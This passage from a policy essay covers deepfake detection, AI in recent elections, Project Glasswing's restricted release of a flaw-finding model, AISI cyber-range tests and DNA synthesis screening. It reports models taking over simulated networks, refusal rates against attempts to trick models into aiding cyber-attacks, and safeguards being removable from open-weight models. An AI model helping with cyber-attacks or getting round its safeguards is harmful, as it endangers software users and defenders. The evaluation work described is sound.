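Participants found faces from the two newest generators the easiest to spot, apparently because they looked too polished. The 342 participants who returned five months later had not become significantly worse. But training for a specific generator has the same weakness as a detector, because people need to know which generator to prepare for. General training made participants worse at judging Stable Diffusion's faces. The researchers used the pictures as they came out of the generator, whereas a forger can make fifty and post the best one. Human reviewers also missed most of the Seedance 2.0 videos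 in RA-Bench.

Trying harder doesn't seem to make people much better at spotting deepfakes. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) describes an earlier experiment on deepfake videos in which some people were paid for good answers and others read about the dangers of deepfakes. Neither the money nor the reading improved accuracy, which was 57.6% overall. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis in which brief training or feedback brought only modest gains.

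People are also bad at telling when they are wrong. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but were equally confident about both.

Those error rates also show how adapting through general suspicion can lead people to reject mostly real videos. If people call 72% of fakes and 21% of real videos fake, and one video in 100 is fake, then only about 3% of the videos they reject are fake. Hany Farid, however, estimates that half of the widely viewed content online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. If he is right, about 77% of the rejected videos would be fake, and suspicion would be fairly sensible. His figure is an expert's estimate, and the share of fakes surely varies a lot between a family chat and a feed full of war footage.

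In real disputes, people may not be judging the recording itself. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied comments on an AI-made recording from March 2024, in which General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to discuss ordering soldiers into civilians' homes. Most commenters distrusted the post, but mainly because it clashed with their politics or because of who had shared it. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Some people believed the recording and explained it in a way that suited their side. They might have reached the same views if the recording had been real.

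Asking a chatbot is not yet a good substitute for a detector when a voter suspects a fake. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently challenged election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

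### Elections from 2024 to 2026

2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" in the United States, and experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

Researchers who studied the 2024 elections found limited evidence that AI fakes had done harm. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that the people behind the other half could have made similar content cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 viral AI fakes during that year's British, French and European elections and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation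 its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections, though the company had an interest in reporting a low figure.

CSIS had argued a week before the American vote that fraudsters took up AI quickly because it gave them a large advantage over their old methods. People who spread false stories gained less, it argued, because a real picture with a false caption is easy to make and still works very well. This agrees with CONVEX, where most misleading images on X were real pictures taken out of context.

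But none of these studies measured votes, and small effects are very hard to see. If a fake reached 5% of a million voters and one in 100 of those switched candidates, 500 people would change their vote and the gap between the two candidates would move by 1,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points. That shift would decide a very close race, but a typical opinion poll, with an error of about 3 points either way, could not detect it. The 2024 evidence is good reason to think that deepfakes didn't swing elections by several points, though it can't rule out an effect on a close local contest.

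In 2025 the incidents continued without an obvious effect on results. According to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York briefly posted a deepfake advertisement that attacked Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes, but Mamdani won. In Utah, the lieutenant governor warned voters about an AI-generated image of election results that was posted before the polls closed.

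Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The multiple is so large partly because 2024 spending was small, an implied total of about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements. By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

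Some were deepfakes of opponents. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee. In it, James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appears to smile into the camera and call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. PolitiFact noted that Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and this one came out in March.

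Better detectors would have made little difference to such advertisements, because the sponsor is usually known and journalists can ask whether the footage is real. The missing defence was a label, and more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one count had no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws. As in other cases, the technology for the defence existed, but few people had a reason to use it.

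There seems to be no estimate yet of how many votes the advertisements changed. Spending on them shows only that campaigns expected them to work or found them cheap to make. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a study by the political consultants' trade association suggesting that they could even backfire. Election officials, however, were mainly concerned about inaccurate AI answers and about AI content undermining public trust in the voting process, according to Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026).

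### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Because the public knows about deepfakes, anyone caught on camera can say that the recording is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019. By September 2026, experts quoted by Axios feared that voters would start doubting what was real (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*).

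The best evidence on whether the excuse works comes from five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, mostly in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented reply in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation, either by saying that nobody can tell what is true any more or by blaming political opponents. Everyone then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

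For written stories, both replies raised support by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one. Claiming the story was misinformation also worked better than apologising.

Politicians' denials mostly failed against video. In four comparisons, only one reply raised support significantly, the attack on opponents in November 2022. Participants who saw the footage largely believed it, or at least didn't reward the politician for denying it. A further experiment found that a fact-check could eliminate the support a politician gained by lying.

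These results suggest that deepfakes had added little to the liar's dividend by 2022. A politician can call a written story fake without AI, and a plain denial worked about as well as a claim of misinformation. But most people had seen few convincing AI videos at that point. Between the first experiment and the one in November 2022, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Real video may now be less effective against false denials, and the experiment needs repeating with viewers who have seen AI clips regularly for a year.

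There are signs of this outside the laboratory. CSIS reports that both sides in the war between Israel and Hamas often dismissed real footage as fake, and that Russia's use of synthetic media made Ukrainians much more sceptical of everything they saw online. Such scepticism protects people from fakes but also makes genuine warnings harder to recognise.

A false claim that evidence was faked can help a defendant even if the judges don't believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander on trial for war crimes who claims that the audio was cloned in a video of him giving an unlawful order. The prosecution may then have to find the person who filmed the video, trace every copy and pay for expert analysis, and a case with hundreds of clips could slow down badly. Defendants therefore have a clear incentive to make such claims, though this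 argument isn't based on a count of trials that went wrong.

A signature made by the phone at the moment of filming would settle much of the dispute over whether a video is authentic. Before 2025, ordinary phones could make one only through specialist apps such as ProofMode, and videos that witnesses filmed without such an app cannot be given that signature now. Courts often hear war-crimes cases many years after the events, so this lag will make evidence harder to authenticate for years to come.

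## What the record predicts for cyber and biological defences

The reasons why defences against synthetic media came late suggest five questions to ask about any risky capability:

1. Does one party control access to it? OpenAI could turn away a user of DALL-E 2, but nobody could turn away a user of Stable Diffusion.
2. Can defenders use it before attackers do? Four research teams studied GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model.
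3. Does whoever pays for the defence benefit from it? Banks bought detectors of cloned voices, but families still have none.
4. How many parties have to adopt the defence? One worker can call a finance chief back, whereas Content Credentials need cameras, editing programs and websites to cooperate.
5. Can anyone measure whether it works? Researchers can score a detector, but its score on old fakes is a poor guide to new ones.

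### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The company did not release the model but gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic (2026). *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access program". Glasswing is probably the largest attempt so far at the sequencing Bostrom proposed.

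About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, many of them in power, water, health care and communications.

The restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that had.

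The restriction's effect depends on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of models that attackers could already use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

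Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the partners may have found more because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners already, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. If older models could have found most of the flaws, attackers could have found them too, and the partners gained more from the money and attention than from having the model to themselves.

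### Finding flaws and fixing them

Fixing software flaws became the slow step once they were easy to find. The best public figures are for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's count of reports and fixes for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
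|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The number of reported flaws without a known fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At three a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix them all, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

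These figures make the maintainers look slower than they are. Some fix flaws without announcing it, and some reports describe real flaws that hardly matter in practice. Many reports were also recent, because Anthropic opened an opt-in scanning service for projects in October.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. According to *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, VulnCheck counted the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. The larger number is the better measure of progress. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

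VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is fairer. Of 34 published reports that the new scanning service sent to curl, the project rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and had not yet decided on nine. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but they had checked only 17% of the total.

Even accurate reports can overwhelm a small project. One person runs radare2, a program for analysing software, as a hobby, with a policy of fixing known flaws within 24 hours. The maintainer signed up for the scanning service and got 372 reports at one in the morning. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer's own account, describes them as well written and free of false alarms. By comparison, Mozilla had more than 100 developers working for about two months on its Firefox fixes.

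Companies have a stronger reason to fix their own software, since their customers may leave or sue after a break-in. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security product, with an older public model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes most of the difference in speed to who owns the code. As with detectors, the people who do the work often aren't the ones who benefit, and a volunteer's program may protect thousands of companies that pay nothing for it. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

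A fix also protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly recorded flaws that Anthropic had found, and knew of attacks using two of them. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reported attacks on one flaw that Mythos had found in a file-sharing program. The low number is encouraging, but victims don't notice every attack, and the count leaves out flaws that are still secret.

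### How long the head start lasted

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. AISI reported that Mythos Preview took over one network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had taken over Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released by early June, took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. So a rival was fairly close behind while Glasswing was still restricted.

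By December two OpenAI models had compromised a much better protected network in every completed run, as AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier in some ways because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

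The public gets these models with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber-attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts risky ones, so a persistent attacker may lose access before succeeding.

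None of this applies to a model with open weights, because users can remove its safeguards. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. Counting from April 2026, that lag would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. No published test seems to show that an open model had done so by early December.

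Anthropic held Mythos-class models back from the public for nine weeks and OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, but defenders gained more from the shorter delay. GPT-2 was no use as a defence against its own output, so researchers had to build detectors, which soon went out of date. Defenders could use Mythos Preview itself for much of their work, and the flaws Mozilla fixed in April will stay fixed when newer models are released.

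But the restricted period lasted only 63 days, and by convention someone who finds a software flaw gives the developer 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. A developer who heard of a flaw on the first day could follow the convention and still be working on the fix when the public got a similar model. Under Glasswing, developers fixed flaws in some software, such as parts of Firefox, before that happened, but they did not fix most of the open-source flaws the project uncovered in time.

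### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists order custom-made DNA from companies to develop medicines and vaccines, among many other things. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with the DNA of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This gives defenders an advantage they never had with synthetic media because, unlike a forger, somebody planning a biological attack needs physical materials as well as a computer.

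Leading gene synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen their orders, long before chatbots could discuss biology. A common estimate gives its members about 80% of the market. The share of attackers that screening would stop could be lower, because an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen. Watermarks have the same weakness when a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add them.

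A company that screens DNA orders pays for staff and software, and may lose impatient customers to a competitor that doesn't. Nearly all the benefit goes to the public, so the earlier cases suggest that voluntary screening will remain incomplete. By the end of 2025, neither the United States nor Britain had a law requiring every seller to screen. Under a 2024 American framework, researchers with federal grants were to buy from companies that screen, but the framework didn't cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. British guidance was voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory.

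Screening software also has to keep up with AI. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that this software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, told the software's makers privately and helped them improve it before publishing. The improved software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Image detectors had the same trouble with new generators, but in this case defenders learned of the problem and mostly fixed it before the public heard about it.

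### Novices, vaccines and clean air

The evidence that mid-2025 AI models helped beginners with laboratory work is weak. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with 7% of those without, which was not a significant difference. Only four or five people in each group completed the tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also can't show what the much stronger models of December 2026 would add.

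AI could put defenders at a disadvantage by speeding up the attacker's work more than theirs. Defenders have more time if practical skill remains the main obstacle for attackers. Suppose an attack takes 12 months of design and one month of practical work, while the defence takes one month of design and 12 months of trials and manufacturing. If AI makes design ten times faster, the attack drops from 13 months to 2.2, but the defence only drops from 13 to 12.1. If the attack also takes one month of design and 12 months of practical work, both drop to 12.1 months and neither side gains an advantage.

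Vaccines fit the defender's side of this example. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but Britain did not authorise the first fully tested vaccine, Pfizer and BioNTech's, until December. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this kind of imbalance to grow, because AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less and institutions might hardly speed up at all. American regulators held their key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce it at least 15 days ahead. If most technology speeds up tenfold, a month's delay would do as much harm as ten months' delay does now.

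Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill any kind of germ in indoor air. Unlike a vaccine or a detector, they don't require a sample of the threat, so people can install them years ahead. A school can also protect its pupils without waiting for other schools to act. The owner of a building pays while the occupants get most of the benefit, but cleaner air can also reduce ordinary colds and flu. This gives employers a reason to pay even if no attack comes, because they lose fewer working days to illness.

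In a 2022 forecasting tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a good record on short-term questions) estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) gives their median answers.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
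| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |

The experts' answers imply a risk of about 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05% a year after that. This pattern would fit a dangerous capability arriving first and a defence following a few decades later, though we can't tell from the medians whether the experts had this in mind. The superforecasters' answers imply a roughly constant risk of 0.05% to 0.06% a year. The two groups debated for months and their estimates for 2050 still differed by a factor of about five, so neither set of estimates deserves much confidence.

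### Defensive acceleration and its critics

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a 2023 essay for defensive acceleration, which means putting much more effort into technologies that favour defenders. His examples include clean indoor air, secure software and Community Notes. He prefers this to tight control over AI partly because he distrusts whoever would hold that control.

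The history of synthetic media supports Buterin's view that defence is short of money and effort. Retraining an image detector is cheap, but few organisations pay anyone to keep doing it. However, watermarks and signed photographs went unused for years after engineers knew how to make them, a problem that building more defences would not have fixed. It eventually took a law to get text watermarks into ChatGPT. DNA screening will probably need one too, which means relying on the kind of central authority that Buterin would rather limit.

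Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that defences can keep ahead in every dangerous field. They expect some technologies, such as biological weapons, to be much easier to use than to defend against, and one such technology could be enough for a catastrophe. If five fields each had an independent 90% chance of an adequate defence, the chance of adequate defences in all five would be only 59%. They accept that strict controls on the supply of dangerous technology, which DNA screening aims to provide, could help, but they would rather prepare for an international halt to advanced AI development.

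Their argument is sound within its limits, and the poor results of video detectors support it slightly. But a halt has a similar weakness, because a single country that ignored it might defeat it. Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive precisely because he expected some people to evade bans.

Sotos went further in 2018. In Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, he called it a truism that defensive technology generally lags offensive technology. Synthetic media shows that this is often false of invention, though usually true of deployment. His model is more useful. If *E* people could each end civilisation, and each has a small chance *P* of doing so in any year, then

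median time until disaster ≈ 0.7 / (*E* × *P*).

With 1,000 such people and a chance of 1 in 100,000 each, the median is 70 years. With 10,000 people, it is seven years. In this model, restricting access and improving defences both help by lowering *E*.

But restrictions may not last. In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful technologies are too intertwined to separate. He thought that secrecy might last five years and that any separation would break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years could be very valuable if powerful AI is coming soon, but both had in mind periods far longer than nine weeks.

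A government could try to gain more time with the policy Koh and Sanguanmoo study in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't reverse the decision. It may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The regulator caps how far the company can go in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

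They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or wants. The cap stops the company from going faster than the regulator would choose. The company goes slower only if it has bad news or wants to wait for more information, and society benefits from that caution too. This policy is also the only one with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

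The proof assumes a single company and a cap it can't evade. If a developer is seven months ahead of its competitors, a cap on that developer alone can cause a delay of at most about seven months. A longer delay would require capping all of its competitors too, including those abroad and those that publish open weights.

### Where the comparison with synthetic media fails

The outlook for defence is better in software than in synthetic media in one important respect, because software repairs last. If developers find and fix flaws faster than they introduce new ones, the number remaining should fall. Developers can also scan a program for flaws before releasing it. The present backlog might therefore be difficult but temporary.

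The comparison with synthetic media is too optimistic about biology. Deepfakes have done serious harm to many people, but society could learn from each incident. An engineered pandemic could kill millions the first time. Defences against such rare events are also hard to evaluate. Twenty years without an attack might mean that DNA screening works, or that nobody tried.

The funding gap may not recur in cyber and biological defence either. Investors fund image and voice generators because customers want images and voices, but there is no comparable market for engineered diseases. Medical research receives a lot of public and private money, and it produces vaccines and treatments as well as knowledge that an attacker could misuse. Software security is already a large industry with paying customers, unlike deepfake detection in 2017.

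### Predictions

The table lists claims, based on these arguments, that later events could refute. The first is based on the present rate of repairs, three a day. At that rate, maintainers would by November 2026 have fixed about a third of the flaws that Anthropic had already reported, so the claim allows for them to speed up somewhat. The claim about open weights allows twelve months, slightly more than the longest gap AISI measured in 2025. The 100 days in the last row is a target that the G7 countries backed in 2021 for new vaccines.

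| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| In November 2027, maintainers will have fixed fewer than half of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported to them. | Anthropic's public count shows fixes for half or more. |
| During 2027, equally serious flaws will wait at least twice as long for a fix in volunteers' projects as in companies' own products. | A study that matches flaws by severity finds a smaller difference. |
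| By 7 April 2027, anyone will be able to download a model that completes both of the networks that Mythos Preview completed. | AISI tests the best open-weight models available on that date and none completes both. |
| If the United States has no law by the end of 2027 that makes every seller of synthetic genes screen orders, some American sellers will still not be doing so. | An audit finds that all of them screen without such a law. |
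| By the end of 2030, no country will have modern air-cleaning equipment in most of its schools unless its government requires it or pays for it. | A national survey finds such equipment in most schools without either. |
| In the next pandemic caused by a new virus, the first vaccine will take more than 100 days from the publication of the genetic sequence to authorisation. | A regulator authorises one within 100 days. |
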